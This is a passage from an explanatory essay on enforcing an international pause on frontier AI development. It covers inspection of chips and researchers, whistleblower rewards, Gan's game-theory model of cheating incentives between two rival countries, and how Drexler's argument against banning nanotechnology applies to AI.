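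Some ideas that work on eight chips fail on thousands, so developers often have to repeat experiments at a larger scale. Some of the most important advances also help much more in large models than in small ones. An illegal project might therefore make many discoveries in secret but need a conspicuous data centre to learn which of them are useful in large models.

Inspectors could also watch the researchers. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people, perhaps fewer, have skills that would help advance the most capable systems. He lists 28 ways to check on them and their employers, from interviews and search warrants to full-time auditors like those the American nuclear regulator has stationed at power plants since 1978. Several are untested, and he admits that one of them, the lie detector, is unreliable.

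Whistleblowers are among the more promising ways to enforce a pause. The scientists who knew about He Jiankui's edited embryos seem to have had no obvious place to report him. Scher wants secure reporting channels and large rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

A law could discourage most of the work even if some people evaded it. Investors would leave, and few scientists would risk prison. Scher guesses that effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If it fell to 10 per cent and progress slowed in proportion, the hundredfold saving in computation would take about 42 years instead of four. But progress might slow much less than effort, since the people who carried on could be the most talented or determined.

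The estimate also assumes that people do the research. AI companies are trying to automate it, and Scher expects AI systems to do much or all of it before long. A secret project could then run many copies of an AI system that does research and employ few people who might report the project. Inspectors could at least monitor the AI systems at declared companies more closely than they could ethically monitor people.

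### A pause that becomes harder to keep

Computing power also grows during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how this affects an agreement between two countries, one of which starts six months ahead. In the main example, the country behind would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. This is twice its original lag because it makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes.

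If both countries pause AI development but keep installing computers, a secret programme that begins later in the pause would move faster and leave the other country less time to find it and respond. This follows from Gan's assumptions that computing power doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year.

Each country weighs the value of cheating against the risk of being caught. In Gan's invented units, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A cheat who is caught ends up in the race, so it stands to gain 0.7 or lose 1.5. By the cheating condition given earlier, the chance of detection has to be at least

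0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5) ≈ 32 per cent.

When there is less time, inspectors have to search harder to keep the chance at 32 per cent. The cost of inspections to each country, in the same units, is about 10.3 divided by the number of months the cheat needs to catch up. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will accept inspections that cost it more than that.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring |
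|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 after 18.9 months, and the agreement is then no longer worth keeping. Halving the cost of monitoring would let cooperation last until month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research would make cooperation more valuable and extend the limit to month 25.5. If a country needed two months to respond after an alarm, the limit would fall to month 10.9.

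The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China pause AI development for five years from 2035, more than three times as long as the main example allows. More closely matched rivals would have even less time. A country six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would work at the original monitoring cost.

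Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. He counts the money spent on monitoring but not the exposure of secrets, which Coe and Vaynman considered the main obstacle to arms control. He also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is valuable in itself. In his example the leader still finishes first if it restarts on schedule, so a country that cared only about finishing first would have less reason to cheat. The more general result, that a fixed gap in ability offers less protection as computing power grows, depends much less on the chosen numbers. It also suggests that the time to respond would shrink more slowly if governments limited the production of new chips as well as their use.

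A 32 per cent chance of detection may deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but it would fail to stop 68 per cent of the attempts that somebody made anyway. Suppose one success could be disastrous and the countries wanted no more than a 5 per cent chance that an attempt would escape detection in the first twelve-month window. By Gan's formula they would need

ln(20) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.25 detections a month, at a cost of 27 × 0.25 ≈ 6.7,

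or more than four times what either would be willing to pay.

### Distrust and the price of waiting

Rivals sign arms treaties because they distrust each other, so distrust alone does not rule out an agreement. But a government may refuse to let a rival's inspectors see its computers. Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors to take data away and would keep AI chips apart from other equipment. Scher also suggests having AI programs read a company's code and report only possible breaches. Both the inspectors and the company would have to trust these programs, and the inspectors would need proof that the programs had read all the code.

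Under the draft treaty, companies would also show officials all the code and data for any training run above 10²² FLOP. Chinese and American inspectors could each refuse approval, so a government might use safety as an excuse to hold back a rival's industry. Simpler rules, such as a limit on the number of chips at a site, would expose less information but allow more cheating.

Amodei also objects that a pause would delay great benefits. Some people would die of diseases that a better model might have helped to cure. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep existing models and continue developing specialised medical ones, and that the remaining benefits don't justify even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. Their argument depends heavily on that figure. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome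 if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most gave a lower one. A person who thinks the danger is one in a thousand could reasonably accept inspections of large projects and still oppose a halt lasting decades.

Governments could also abuse the powers needed to enforce a pause, which would include tracking chips and watching scientists, perhaps for a generation. The authors accept this risk but think that a race to build superintelligence could leave ten or fewer people in control of it. Critics can answer that governments would have these powers from the day the treaty took effect, whereas nobody knows whether anyone can build a superintelligence and keep control of it.

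One country also can't avoid these problems by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing to stop the rest of the world, somebody else might catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues think the two countries could persuade or pressure almost everyone else to join, but they acknowledged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to try.

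### How much of Drexler's case applies

Drexler gave two reasons why a ban on assemblers would fail: nobody could say where the forbidden work began, and inspectors could not find it. The first applies to AI with little change. Models improve in small steps, most of which are useful, and developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before they train it. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is an artificial line, chosen partly because people can count operations, and better methods would make models below it more dangerous each year. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately for thirty days in an emergency. That is quicker than most treaties allow, but somebody would first have to notice that models below the limit had become more dangerous.

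His second argument only partly applies. Inspectors have a good chance of finding a data centre with thousands of chips, but very little chance of finding eight chips in an office. Finding a finished model would be harder still, because it is a computer file that anyone with access can copy. Scher and colleagues therefore want development to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. Otherwise, governments would have to control the computers that run it as well as those that train new ones. Some developers already give their model files away. On 1 December 2026 Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, announced Ergo, a large model that anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines, as Phillips reported. If such a model later turned out to be dangerous, inspectors could not recall all the copies.
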